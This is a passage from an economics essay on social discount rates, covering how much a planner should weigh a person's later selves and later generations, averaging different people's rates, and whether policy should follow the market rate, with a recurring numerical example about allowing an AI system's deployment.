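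The conclusion therefore holds even if people don't discount the past. In the table, the planner is more patient even than a person with φ = 1, who values past and present equally. In Caliendo and Findley's example, a worker who values every past year as highly as the present still wishes at 65 that he had saved about twice as much. How strongly people discount the past affects the size of the correction, but the correction changes direction only if φ is above 1/β.

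Experiments mostly confirm that people would rather have pain behind them, but estimates of how strong the preference is differ. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, review earlier work in which adults imagined not knowing whether they had already suffered ten painful events or would suffer one in the future. Most hoped for the ten past events if amnesia was going to erase the memory, but participants showed no clear preference if the memory was about to return. In another experiment, without amnesia, most people stopped preferring past pain as soon as there was more of it than of future pain. People's apparent concern about past pain may therefore be partly a dislike of the painful memories they would have in the future.

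*Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* (2021) describes a well-known study in which people asked for 60% more pay for boring work they had yet to do than for the same work already done. It also describes a result that goes against Caplin and Leahy: when people answered by moving a slider between "yesterday" and "tomorrow", most preferred a disgusting meal to be in the future. The researchers suspected that people imagined they might find a way to make a future meal less bad, in which case their answers are little evidence of how much weight they give the past. Still, a preference that reverses with the wording of the question is weak evidence for any precise conclusion.

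These experiments also mostly concern short episodes of pleasure and pain, whereas a planner has to weigh decades. For bad events that people don't experience directly, such as losing someone's respect without finding out, *Future bias in action* reports that most people did not prefer them to be in the past. That would make φ higher for some parts of welfare, but it doesn't support a φ that exceeds 1 and grows with distance.

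Regret is even weaker evidence. Caplin and Leahy cite a study by DeGenova (1992), in which people looking back on their lives most regretted not spending more time on education. Education takes effort early and brings benefits late, so the finding fits the theory. But a person who regrets leaving school may have left because she underestimated what staying would do for her, not because she was impatient.

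Some economists will distrust all this evidence because nobody can choose the past, so no choice reveals φ. But the standard practice of treating today's ranking as the measure of a whole life also relies on an implicit assumption, either that φ equals 1/β or that later rankings don't matter.

### One person or many?

Caplin and Leahy offer a reason for a planner to treat a person's later rankings as if they belonged to someone else. They borrow a thought experiment from Rawls and ask whether the young worker who pays for a pension or the old woman who lives on it would speak for the person in an impartial negotiation about it. They think each has a fair claim and that the planner should find a compromise.

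Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, defend discounting on the grounds that a person's distant later self is arguably not fully her, so discounting that self's welfare is no more irrational than discounting a stranger's. This is a good reply to anyone who calls users irrational, but Caplin and Leahy don't make that claim. The argument also helps Caplin and Leahy's case for intervention. If the later self is like a stranger, a user who harms it imposes something like an externality, and few economists object to correcting externalities.

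The opposite objection is stronger. If the young worker and the pensioner are the same person, her choice today harms no one else. She only sees her life from different points in time, and her wish at 65 that she had spent less at 25 is just as biased towards the present as her wish at 25 to spend. This bias is a reason to doubt the older self's ranking, but it is equally a reason not to let the younger self's ranking decide.

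It also matters what a ranking measures. On one view, which Caplin and Leahy trace to the economist William Stanley Jevons, it measures how happy a person feels at the time, including her memories and anticipation. A planner who counts only today's self then ignores the happiness she will feel later, and counting a holiday several times is right because she enjoys it several times. On the other view, which they trace to Paul Samuelson, she enjoys the holiday only while she is on it, and the ranking measures how she would trade one period against another. Weights of 1, 1.9 and 2.71 are then hard to defend, since the welfare in each period occurs only once.

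Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin argued in 1997 that the planner should ignore the rankings and look only at the welfare people experience in each period. Caplin and Leahy object that this separates social choice from private choice entirely. If the planner adds up that welfare, every period gets a weight of 1, so a planner who finds the theory of selves too strange may still end up not discounting the future.

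People may also already give their later selves some weight. *Backward Discounting* (Ray, Vellodi and Wang, 2017) models a person who anticipates how she will look back on her life. With an interest rate of 3% and a discount rate of 1%, a thirty-year-old saves 34% of her income if she follows only her present ranking, and 47% if she gives equal weight to the ranking she will have at 65. If an economist inferred her discount rate from her savings, the estimate would already include some of her concern for that later self, so a planner who then added the full correction would count the later self twice.

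### The charge of paternalism

Most economists have ignored lower social discount rates or dismissed them as paternalistic. Caplin and Leahy reply that their planner only combines the rankings a person holds at different ages and has no views of her own about how anyone should live. The policy could still be paternalistic in a broader sense, depending on whether the government gives orders or changes incentives.

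They also deny that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people are the best judges of what they want, is an axiom. Societies already make exceptions to it, such as giving parents power over children. They think the principle is appealing mainly because real planners often lack the information or the motive to do better, so it is often best to let people make their own mistakes. This is a reason for caution about intervening, but it doesn't show that a person's ranking today is the right measure of their welfare.

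Caplin and Leahy therefore prefer to use prices. To make a person with β = 0.95 save as if she did not discount at all, the government has to multiply her gross return on savings by 1/0.95. If the market pays 3%, she has to receive 8.4%. That would be a very large subsidy, whereas existing taxes on income and capital gains reduce the return.

Ray and colleagues suggest the milder method of showing people the regret they are likely to feel. Gerry Collins, a 55-year-old Irishman dying of lung cancer, expressed regret for his past decisions in a series of advertisements, and by an anecdotal estimate the campaign led more than 60,000 people to try to stop smoking. An advertisement leaves the decision to the current self, whereas a subsidy or ban that shifts welfare to later selves makes the current self worse off by her own ranking, as Caplin and Leahy acknowledge in their 2023 review. She also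 cannot get compensation from the selves who gain.

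## Counting later generations and people who disagree

Caplin and Leahy's planner treats one person at different ages as several people, and much of the resistance to their theory comes from that step. That objection doesn't apply to children and grandchildren, who are separate people. A planner who counts them directly, as well as through their parents' concern for them, also discounts the future less than the parents do.

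### Parents and children

Suppose a parent consumes c₀ and her child will later consume c₁. The parent values the outcome at

u(c₀) + βu(c₁)

where u(c) is the welfare a person gets from consuming c, and β is the weight the parent gives to her child's welfare relative to her own. The child cares only about u(c₁). If the planner gives the parent's ranking a weight of 1 and the child's a weight of α, she maximises

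u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + αu(c₁) = u(c₀) + (β + α)u(c₁)

If β = 0.6, α = 0.2 and generations are 30 years apart, the parent's weight of 0.6 corresponds to a discount rate ρ of 1.7% a year. The planner's weight is 0.8, which corresponds to 0.7% a year. If α were 0.4, the planner would not discount at all.

In a longer family line, the planner has to give each generation its own weight. If she gives a weight to the child but not to the grandchild, the grandchild's welfare counts for 0.36 through the grandparent and 0.12 through the child, or 0.48 in total. That is 0.6 times the child's 0.8, so after the first generation the planner discounts as steeply as the parents do. To keep her discount factor at 0.8, she has to give the child a weight of 0.2, the grandchild 0.16, the next generation 0.128 and so on. The grandchild then counts for 0.64, which is 0.8 times 0.8.

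A simpler rule gives a weight of 1 to the living generation and 0.2 to the next one, but a planner who follows it will change her plans. At first she values the grandchild at 0.6 of the child. A generation later, when the child is the living adult, she values the grandchild at 0.8 of the child and wants to save more than she had planned. Bernheim (1989), in *Intergenerational Altruism, Dynastic Equilibria and Social Welfare*, found that altruism between generations ordinarily makes a planner's aims inconsistent over time. One remedy he considers is for the planner to commit to respecting the preferences of generations that have died.

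Bernheim also found that, under fairly weak conditions, families who pass on wealth by their own choice don't reach the outcome a planner would choose. The two-generation case suggests why. A parent who leaves a bequest has chosen its size so that one more unit would do equally well, by her own ranking, in her hands or her child's. The planner gives the child more weight, so she would always want the bequest to be larger. How much families save therefore doesn't settle how much a planner should want them to save. (Whether she should respond with a lower discount rate or simply transfer money to the young is a separate question.)

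### Does the child count twice?

One objection is that the planner's sum counts the child's welfare twice, once through β and once through α. Feng and Ke (2017) note in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* that Hammond, James Mirrlees and Robin Boadway have all argued that a planner should leave people's altruistic discounting out of the sum.

Without the double counting, the planner maximises u(c₀) + αu(c₁), where α is the weight on the child's utility. Her discount rate then depends on α and need not equal the parent's 1.7%. At α = 0.2 it is 5.4%, and at α = 1 it is zero. An economist who removes the double counting and gives parent and child equal weight therefore ends up more patient than the planner he criticised.

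Some economists would keep both terms because they measure different things. If a parent's own life goes better when her child thrives, a gain to the child benefits two people, and the planner can count both benefits, just as it would count two people who enjoy the same park. This seems right if β describes the parent's own wellbeing. It works less well if β is the parent's opinion about how much her child matters, because the planner would then be adding an opinion about the child's welfare to the welfare itself. Keeping both terms would also give a child with many devoted relatives more weight than an orphan, which is hard to defend as a principle of public policy.

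The dispute may matter less than it seems to. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, considers a planner who adds up the preferences of past, present and future generations in a world where population keeps growing. If the planner gives future generations enough weight, altruism towards descendants has almost no effect on how she ranks policies. A simpler case without population growth gives some idea of how this can happen. Suppose the planner's weight on each generation's preferences is 0.9 times the weight on the one before, and every generation has a long line of ancestors who discounted at β = 0.6. The child is counted more than once, but including the ancestors' concern triples the weight on every generation's consumption, so each generation's consumption still gets 0.9 times the weight of the one before.

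### Effects on inequality

In *Inequality and Social Discounting*, Farhi and Werning (2007) give later generations positive weights that shrink towards zero, like the sequence 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 above. They ask what happens to inequality when a planner insures people against periods of unusual need. Only the people insured know how great their needs are, so the planner has to discourage false claims by giving those who claim more today less in the future. Some of that loss falls on their descendants.

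If the planner values only the first generation, the most efficient scheme lets these gains and losses accumulate forever. Inequality grows without bound, and every family's consumption eventually approaches zero. (Total consumption needn't fall, because a shrinking number of families has a growing share of it.) If the planner's discount factor is even slightly higher than the private one, a family's consumption tends to return towards the average, the distribution becomes stable, and no family is trapped in misery. This is a theorem about an ideal insurance scheme, not a forecast of inequality in any real country, but it means that a planner who ignores later generations can't assume that their parents' altruism will protect them.

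A low social discount rate also seems to favour the young over older people alive today. Suppose the market pays 6% and the planner discounts consumption at 1.5%. A 20-year-old who can save freely values a dollar today as much as the $36.60 it would grow to by the time she is 80. The planner values $36.60 for an 80-year-old in 60 years as much as $14.90 for an 80-year-old today. So the planner appears to value a dollar for the 20-year-old as much as almost $15 for today's 80-year-old.

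Eden drew inferences of this kind in an earlier paper. *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* (2026) shows that if people differ in more than age, these inferences are valid only for people who place the same private value on an extra dollar and are alike in whatever else bears on the policy. For instance, a 20-year-old who can't borrow may value a dollar today at far more than its savings return, in which case the discount rate alone doesn't determine whom the planner favors.

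### Averaging people's discount rates

So far, all parents have discounted at the same rate. Suppose instead that half the population discounts welfare at 1% a year and the other half at 5%. A planner who adds up people's valuations averages the weights they give to later welfare, which gives a different result from averaging the two rates and using 3%.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Constant rate that gives this weight | Rate for one more year's delay |
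|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.344 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.00005 | 0.068 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

At 200 years the impatient half contributes almost nothing to the average, so each further year of delay reduces the average at the patient half's rate. The same happens with any mixture of constant rates, as long as the lowest has some weight. In the running example, the harm counts for 34.4, up from 22.3 at a flat 3% but still less than the benefit of 50.

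The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made this kind of averaging well known in papers of 1998 and 2001, which dealt with uncertainty about the rate on consumption. In the second paper, he surveyed economists and fitted a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long tail of high values, to their answers. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) gives the resulting weight on a benefit t years away as [θ/(θ + t)]^λ, where λ and θ describe the shape and spread of opinion. The rate for one more year's delay is then λ/(θ + t). With λ = 1 and θ = 33.3, for example, this rate starts at 3%, falls to 1.2% after 50 years and approaches zero, because a gamma distribution includes some rates very close to zero.

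Surveys of this kind mix disagreements about values (ρ and η) with different forecasts of growth, as Antony Millner has pointed out. Averaging the forecasts makes sense if nobody knows which is correct, but averaging the values assumes that everyone's opinion should have a share in the decision. Someone who thinks discounting is wrong has no reason to accept that assumption.

The choice of what to average can greatly change the result. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, estimated ρ and η for 79,273 people in 76 countries. They used each person's preferences to calculate a social cost of carbon, which is the value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The average of these costs was 6 times the cost for a person with average preferences, and up to 200 times in some sensitivity tests. In the two-person example, a harm of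 100 units a century from now counts for 18.7 if the planner averages weights and 5.0 if she averages rates.

A range from 6 to 200 suggests that the most patient people greatly influence the result, though how much depends on the horizon. If one of those 79,273 people did not discount at all and everyone else discounted at 3%, that person would contribute half of the average weight on welfare 376 years from now, but would make no visible difference to the weight on a harm in 50 years. It would therefore be a mistake to use the lowest rate for every long-term decision just because the average tends towards it.

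When everyone suffers a harm together, the planner only has to average the weights. With ordinary consumption, the planner can also decide who consumes when. Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser studied a group that divides a fixed income efficiently at each date. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, describe their result and extend it to a group that shares a productive resource and chooses how much of it to consume. In both cases the group's rate is an average of its members' rates, with more weight on members who are more tolerant of changes in their consumption. If η = 1, the weights are shares of consumption.

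Suppose the resource yields 3% a year. With η = 1, each person's consumption grows at 3% minus that person's ρ, so the patient person's grows by 2% a year and the impatient person's shrinks by 2%. If they start with equal consumption, the patient person has 88% of the total after 50 years and 98% after 100. The group's rate falls to 1.5% and then 1.1%, as in the last column of the table. Heal and Millner show that if a single agent's choices match the group's, that agent's rate of time preference must approach the lowest rate in the group.

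In the model, the impatient people live forever and get what they wanted, a large share early and very little later. But over a real century, the people left with very little would be their descendants, who never agreed to the exchange.

### Plans that do not last

A planner who averages weights will sometimes abandon her plans. Suppose she must decide today whether companies may deploy the AI system in 50 years. The benefit of 50 units would arrive in year 50 and the harm of 100 units in year 100. Using the average weights above, she counts the benefit at 17.2 and the harm at 18.7, so she forbids deployment. In year 50 she averages again, counting years from that date. The benefit then counts for 50 and the harm for 34.4, so she allows it.

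The patient half of the population still opposes deployment in year 50, and the impatient half still supports it. But today the impatient half cares little about anything that happens in year 50, so its support adds little to the sum. Once year 50 arrives, it cares about that year as much as the patient half does, so its support adds more.

Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that this problem is very general. In Heal and Millner's summary, any rule that combines people's preferences efficiently either copies one person's preferences or is inconsistent over time. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a company that sets dividends for shareholders with different discount rates. Simply averaging their valuations is enough to cause it.

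One solution is for the planner to keep using the weights she would have given people at the start. By year 50 the patient half then has 88% of the influence, the harm counts for 54.4 against a benefit of 50, and the ban stays in place. According to Feng and Ke, Millner and Heal showed that the conflict with efficiency disappears if we require only that the planner stick to her plans. The drawback is that her judgement depends on the date. Two people alive in year 50 have unequal influence because of how a planner would have weighed their preferences 50 years earlier.

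A related difficulty arises for software that acts for several people. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies how to choose the best strategy when each person has a different discount factor. It cites a proof by Pitis that no reward based only on the current situation can represent their combined objective. The example above illustrates why, since the correct weights are equal in year 0 but 88% and 12% in year 50, even if nothing else has changed. The paper shows that a computer can still find good strategies efficiently, under mild assumptions about how far apart the discount factors are.

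Heal and Millner prefer to change the rule for revising plans. If the original plan was efficient, any later change will make somebody worse off by her own ranking, so a rule requiring unanimous consent would keep the plan in place. In the example, the patient half would veto deployment in year 50. They think this rule suits public decisions. It would work less well over 50 years than over five, because many of those entitled to a veto would have had no part in the original agreement. A veto also protects whatever plan came first. If the government had begun by permitting deployment, the impatient half could use the same rule to stop a later ban.

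### Why a constant rate means copying one person

The planner could avoid inconsistency by using one constant discount rate. But if she must also approve every policy that everyone alive today prefers, that rate has to be the rate of someone alive today. Feng and Ke prove a version of this result in two steps. First, John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner who always respects unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum of people's valuations. Second, a weighted sum of valuations with different constant discount rates does not itself have a constant rate.

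Over 50 years, the patient person's discount factor is 0.607 and the impatient person's is 0.082. With equal weights, the average is 0.344 after 50 years and 0.187 after 100. A constant rate that gives 0.344 after 50 years would give 0.344², or 0.119, after 100. Different weights would change these numbers, but the average of the squared factors is always larger than the square of the average factor, unless one person has all the weight.

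A planner who uses the constant rate anyway will sometimes overrule everybody. For example, a policy might bring a benefit of 15 units of welfare now, a loss of 100 in 50 years and a benefit of 140 in 100 years. The patient person values it at +5.9 because she gives the distant benefit a lot of weight, and the impatient person values it at +7.7 because he gives the loss almost none. The planner, with a factor of 0.344, values it at −2.8 and rejects it.

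### Including every generation

Feng and Ke keep the constant discount rate but change who has to agree. Under their condition, intergenerational Pareto, the planner has to approve a policy only when everyone alive today and everyone in every later generation prefers it. Under the usual condition, the planner must let the living ruin the environment for their own benefit if they all want to, but under Feng and Ke's the planner need not, because later generations would object. They add that the planner must give positive weight to every person in every generation. In their model, each person lives for one period, cares about what later generations consume, and has a child who inherits her tastes and way of discounting.

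The planner can now use a constant discount rate without copying anyone, but she has to be patient. If everyone has the same tastes, she must be more patient than the least patient person, so in the two-person example her rate must be below 5%. If tastes differ, she must be more patient than the most patient person, so her rate must be below 1%. Tastes differ in this sense when nobody's utility function is a weighted combination of other people's, which Feng and Ke regard as the normal case. For people whose discount rates fall over time, the comparison is with their long-run rates, and the lower limit on the planner's patience holds once the horizon is long enough.

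To see why tastes matter, suppose a patient family cares only about forests and an impatient family only about roads. Over a generation of 30 years, the patient parent's discount factor is 0.741 and the impatient parent's is 0.223. The planner gives forests and roads a weight of 0.5 each today. If the planner's own discount factor is 0.8, she must give each a weight of 0.4 in the next generation. The patient parent's concern for the future accounts for 0.370 of the weight on forests, leaving 0.030 for her child's own preferences. The impatient parent's concern accounts for only 0.112 of the weight on roads, leaving 0.288 for his child's.

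If the planner's factor is 0.7, the weight on forests has to be 0.35. The patient parent already supplies more than that, so her child would need a negative weight. The planner's factor therefore has to be higher than every parent's. If both families cared about the same things, only the total weight would matter, and the planner could give most of today's weight to the impatient parent.

In the running example, a planner who meets these conditions counts the harm at more than 60.7 and stops deployment. Feng and Ke suggest that their result may justify the near-zero ρ in the Stern Review. The argument is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to think discounting is wrong.

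It has awkward consequences, though. One person can determine the limit for everybody. If the future is finite and a single person doesn't discount at all, the planner has to give later generations more weight than the present one. Zero was the most common answer when Drupp and his colleagues surveyed experts. In the example with forests and roads, the impatient family's child gets almost ten times as much weight of his own as the patient family's child, to make up for a parent who cares less.

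The limit also jumps from the least patient person to the most patient as soon as tastes differ slightly. Feng and Ke acknowledge this jump and treat it as evidence against the case with identical tastes. But when tastes are nearly the same, a planner below the new limit would overrule everyone only in a narrow set of choices that depend on those small differences, so the violation seems less serious than the theorem suggests. Much of the required patience also comes from holding the discount rate constant. A planner who lets her rate fall over time could include every generation and still discount the next 50 years at more than 1%, but she may later revise her plans.

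### Planners who might change their minds

In the methods above, the planner only combines other people's views about discounting. Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, instead considers planners who have their own views but accept that these might change. He shows that all such planners agree on the discount rate for the very long run, even if their views otherwise differ.

An earlier draft, Millner's *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, explains the idea with two camps of experts. Each camp has its own discount factor, β₁ or β₂, which it applies to society's wellbeing next year. But next year there will again be two camps with different ideas of what wellbeing is. A dogmatic expert uses only her own camp's idea. A nondogmatic one gives her own camp's idea a weight of w and the other's a weight of 1 − w. The first camp's valuation today is then

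V₁ = U₁ + β₁[wV₁′ + (1 − w)V₂′]

where U₁ is its measure of this year's welfare, and V₁′ and V₂′ are the two camps' valuations next year. Next year's valuations depend in the same way on those of the year after, so each further year mixes the two discount factors again. After enough mixing, both camps discount an extra year by the same amount.

The table applies this to camps that discount at 1% and 5% but agree on everything else. The last two columns give the present weight of the 100-unit harm 50 years from now.

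| Weight on own camp's view next year (w) | Long-run rate | Harm, according to the patient camp | Harm, according to the impatient camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% or 5% | 60.7 | 8.2 |
| 99% | 1.8% | 47.8 | 14.5 |
| 90% | 2.8% | 26.6 | 21.8 |
| 50% | 3.0% | 23.0 | 22.1 |

The camps come close to agreement long before the very long run. Doubt of 1% a year is enough to make the patient camp accept the AI system, because it lowers the harm from 60.7 to below the benefit of 50. Averaging moves the long-run rate to 1%, and Feng and Ke's conditions require a rate below that. Millner's planners, however, usually settle on a rate between those of the two camps. Their rate approaches 1% only if both camps are almost certain of their own views, and at w = 99.9%, for example, it is 1.1%.

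For the rate on consumption, the experts also have to agree on the growth term, ηg. If consumption grows, they all end up using the lowest η among them, because extra consumption in the distant future loses the least value under that η, and its value under that η comes to dominate the sum. If growth is 2% and the camps have an η of 1 and 2, the long-run growth term is 2%, not the 3% average.

Whether the patient camp should make this concession depends on why it gives weight to the other view. In the draft, experts do so to avoid imposing their opinions on people who will disagree with them. Someone who accepts Sidgwick's argument can reply that people harmed in 50 years matter just as much even if the planners of that time think otherwise. In the published article, planners do so because they are unsure of their own judgements. This reason is harder to dismiss, because Sidgwick's follower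 might be mistaken too. But doubting now whether discounting is wrong is different from predicting that one will later change one's mind, since people can change their minds for bad reasons.

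## The case for using people's own discount rate

Economists usually let people judge what things are worth to them. If commuters will pay £3 to save ten minutes, the government uses that figure when it decides whether to build a railway, even if others think the commuters should value their time less. In a 1970 book on public investment, Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz found it "hard to see why the revealed preference of individuals should be disregarded" when the choice is between one date and another. Preferring a benefit this year to a slightly larger one next year is a preference like any other. So is people's concern for their families. As Arrow remarked in a later paper, people save partly for their heirs, so their saving already reflects how much weight they give those heirs.

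### Who the government answers to

The economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens. The users of an AI system can vote a government out, but the people the system may harm in 50 years can't, and anyone can claim to speak for them. On this view, a planner has no mandate to replace the users' 3% discount rate with 0.1%. Pigou had taken the opposite view, that the government is a "trustee for unborn generations".

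Broome (1992), in a book on the costs of global warming, quotes both men but doesn't settle their argument. He asks which policy is best, and the answer depends partly on future people's wellbeing, whoever the government works for. He leaves to political theorists the separate question of whether a government may impose the best policy on voters who don't want it. Marglin's axiom can therefore limit what a government does about later welfare, but it doesn't affect how much that welfare is worth. The axiom is also too strong, because children can't vote either, and few people think a government should care about them only as much as adult voters do. *Retrieving the Civic Dimension* argues more broadly that choosing a social rate already involves assumptions about citizenship and about what a political society owes to other generations.

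Even a government that accepts Marglin's axiom might not use the discount rate implied by its citizens' saving. Marglin and Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, showed in the early 1960s that people who care about others may vote for more saving than they would choose alone. Sen (1967) discusses this "isolation paradox" in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*.

In a hypothetical community of 1,000 adults with one child each, every adult gives a weight of 1 to her own consumption, 0.5 to her child's, and 0.001 to that of each other adult or child. A unit saved today provides 1.5 units for the next generation. If she saves a unit for her child, she loses 1 and gains 0.75, so she doesn't save. If a vote would make everyone save one unit, she counts a loss of 1 for herself and about 1 for the other adults, against a gain of 0.75 for her child and about 1.5 for the other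 children. The total gain is about 2.25 and the total loss is about 2, so she votes in favour.

The result depends on how much she values other people's children relative to other adults. If she values them half as much, the same ratio as between her own child and herself, the gain from the vote falls to 1.5 and she votes against it. The paradox therefore requires people who favour themselves over their own children but don't favour other adults over other people's children. That may well describe many voters, but we can't tell from their savings.

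### Why a patient planner may still want the market return

There is also an efficiency argument, which holds even if the planner cares a lot about later generations. In their 2023 review, Caplin and Leahy begin with a market in which everyone can borrow and lend at the same rate, say 5%. With η = 1, someone whose ρ is 1% will plan for her consumption to grow by 4% a year, and someone whose ρ is 5% will keep his constant. By the Ramsey rule, both then discount an extra unit of consumption at 5%. If they didn't, they could gain by borrowing or lending more. A public project that returns 2% is worse for both of them than lending at 5%, so the planner doesn't have to decide whose impatience to respect.

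Suppose, though, that the planner discounts consumption at only 1%. She can spend 100 units today on a project that returns 2% a year, which yields 272 units in 50 years. At her rate, those 272 units are worth 165 today, so she would approve the project. But 100 units invested at 5% would grow to 1,218 over the same period. The people alive then would get more than four times as much for the same sacrifice today.

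She doesn't even need a fund that lasts 50 years. Following work by Guillermo Calvo and Maurice Obstfeld, Caplin and Leahy describe a chain of transfers from old to young. With generations 25 years apart, it works like this:

- The government cancels the project, so today's young people keep the 100 units it would have cost them.
- In 25 years, when they are old, it takes 349 units from them and gives these to the people who are young then. Since 100 units saved at 5% grow to 349, this costs them no more than the project would have.
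- In 50 years, it takes 1,218 units from the second generation, now old, and gives these to the third. The second generation could have saved its 349 units and ended up with 1,218, so it neither gains nor loses.

The third generation receives 1,218 units instead of 272, and nobody is worse off than under the project. Each transfer is between people who are alive at the same time.

A planner's patience still affects how much she wants to pass on to later generations, but it isn't a reason to do so through an investment with a poor return. Once she has made all the transfers she wants, the market rate is also the rate at which she would trade present for future consumption. Caplin and Leahy extend the argument to parents who care about their children. In Farhi and Werning's model such transfers are impossible, but only because each generation dies before the next is born. The argument also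 applies to voters in the isolation paradox, since people who agree to save more together still want a good return. Warr and Wright (1981), in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, found that the market rate was the right one in their model whether or not the paradox arose.

In the running example, refusing to deploy the AI system gives up 50 units now to avoid losing 100 in 50 years. That investment returns 1.4% a year, which is why the verdict changes at that discount rate. If the harm is a loss of consumption, the compensation fund of 8.2 units described earlier does better, since it covers the whole loss and leaves the users with 41.8 of their 50 units. Even the people a low discount rate is meant to protect would then have no reason to object to deployment.

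### When later people can't collect

That conclusion holds only if someone actually pays the compensation. Projects often pass a cost-benefit analysis because the winners could compensate the losers, even though nobody then does. Broome argues that the mere possibility of compensation is no reason to think a project is a good idea.

Governments would be tempted to spend a 50-year fund on something else. If the chance of this is 3% each year, the fund has only a 22.3% chance of surviving. The expected payment from 100 units then falls from 1,218 to 272, the same as the 2% project provides. In the AI example, if the yearly chance is above 3.6%, later people would on average get less than the 100 units they lose, even if the users put their entire benefit of 50 into the fund. The chain of transfers has a similar weakness, because every later government has to continue it.

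Caplin and Leahy accept that transfers may be costly or impossible, and that a project with a low return may then be the best substitute. But they point out that a project is also a kind of transfer, so its benefits have to reach the right people. This is a good reply for a railway, but a weaker one for a harm that the government could prevent, because prevention automatically helps the people who would have suffered, while a compensation scheme has to find them. Caplin and Leahy also doubt that a government should use a project to bind its successors, since a policy meant to benefit future people should look beneficial to them when the time comes. But a later government that raids a compensation fund may be serving its own voters at the expense of the people harmed.

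The argument also fails when money can't make up for the loss. In market theory each good has its own discount rate, which depends on how its price changes over time. Broome argues that the rate for saving lives, and perhaps for relieving pain, should be ρ. Britain long discounted health benefits at a lower rate for the same reason. He saw "absolutely no justification" for the British and American governments' practice of discounting lives like other goods. If the harm in the AI example is deaths, no fund is large enough to make up for it, and the decision again depends on ρ.

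Broome also doubts that we can learn much about the distant future from market rates. These rates come from choices over much shorter periods, and people saving today are unlikely to have allowed for a harm that makes the economy shrink. Caplin and Leahy likewise assume that a project has a guaranteed return and is too small to affect interest rates. They mention that climate policy may be too large for this last assumption.

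### Later selves and the wish to be remembered

A 30-year-old and the 80-year-old she will become never exist at the same time, so no government can later take money from one and give it to the other. Caplin and Leahy therefore think the efficiency argument defeats the argument for a lower rate based on later generations, but not their own, which gives weight to a person's later selves. If users discount both the future and the past at 3%, and growth adds 2%, today's self requires a return of 5%. Her self 50 years from now would be glad she had invested in anything returning more than −1% a year.

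But this answers only half of the efficiency argument, because although the government can't make transfers between selves, it can make a person save at 5%, for example through a pension that she can't draw early. That would do more for her older self than a project that returns 2%. If she can borrow freely or reduce her other savings, she may undo either policy, and a low-return project would then leave her with less to spend at every age. So the theory of later selves is a good reason to encourage saving, but it supports a low-return project only when the project provides something that savings can't buy, such as protection from an injury that money can't put right.

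Caplin and Leahy think the wish to be remembered well could also justify a project that returns less than the market. Their examples are the American national parks and the European Union, which one generation created partly so that later ones would think well of it. People benefit from believing they will be remembered well, whether or not they are. But if a project returns 2% a year for 50 years while the market returns 5%, that belief would have to be worth 77.7 units to people who give up 100. This argument fits easily with respecting people's own preferences, because it adds a benefit for people alive today without changing their discount rate.

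### Six dollars for the young, a hundred for the old

A planner who makes transfers from old to young has to decide how far to go. The previous section showed how a low social rate seems to favour the young. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, concludes that if the market rate is 6% and the social rate is 1.5%, it is better to give $6 to a 20-year-old than $100 to an 80-year-old. (The $6 comes from an approximation. Exact yearly compounding gives $7.40.)

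The reasoning is the same as in the previous section's example, and Eden puts it in a general form. Suppose the planner thinks M dollars for a 20-year-old as good as one dollar for an 80-year-old alive at the same time, and a person needs R dollars at 80 to make up for losing one at 20. The planner's rate on consumption, r, then has to satisfy

(1 + r)^60 = MR

For people who save at 6%, R is 1.06^60, or 33.0, so a planner who treats the two ages equally (M = 1) has to use the market rate. At any lower rate, M is below 1. If 20-year-olds can't borrow as much as they would like, R is higher and M is even lower.

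The result requires only that the planner respect how people spread consumption over their own lives, not that she use a particular formula for welfare. In a standard model where people discount their own welfare at 4% and η is 1, a planner who gives every generation equal weight would let 80-year-olds consume a tenth as much as 20-year-olds. She would do this even in an economy with no growth and no way to invest. At 20, people would rather consume more now and less at 80, so shifting consumption to the young gives every later generation the pattern of consumption it would choose at 20. People who are already old lose, because they consume less now and didn't get to consume more when they were young.

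A defender of the market rate could argue that the 1.5% must be wrong, because few people would accept $6 for the young over $100 for the old. But that conclusion also depends on deferring to a 20-year-old's view of her old age, which is harsher than the planner's. At 6%, a 20-year-old who spends $3 instead of saving it gives up about $100 at age 80. Unless she expects to be richer by then, she is treating her own old age worse than the planner treats today's old people.

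Eden describes several responses to this result. A planner can accept giving the young priority, discount later generations, or overrule people's decisions about their own savings. She can also use different objectives for different policies, treating ages equally when she sets taxes and generations equally when she plans for the climate. A follower of Sidgwick will overrule savers, because he counts welfare at 80 as much as welfare at 20, and a planner who gives weight to people's later selves will overrule them at least partly. Both can combine a low discount rate with equal treatment of the old, but they can't also claim to leave people's own choices alone. For everyone else, the result reveals a conflict in existing policy. A government that respects private saving decisions, pays pensions out of workers' taxes and uses a 1.5% discount rate for climate policy gives the old far more weight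 in one decision than in another.

The severity of the conflict depends on the gap between the two rates. The 6% is an estimate of the return on capital, part of which rewards investors for taking risks. With a market rate of 2.5%, the planner would value $100 for the 80-year-old the same as $56 for the 20-year-old.

### Which rate do people reveal?

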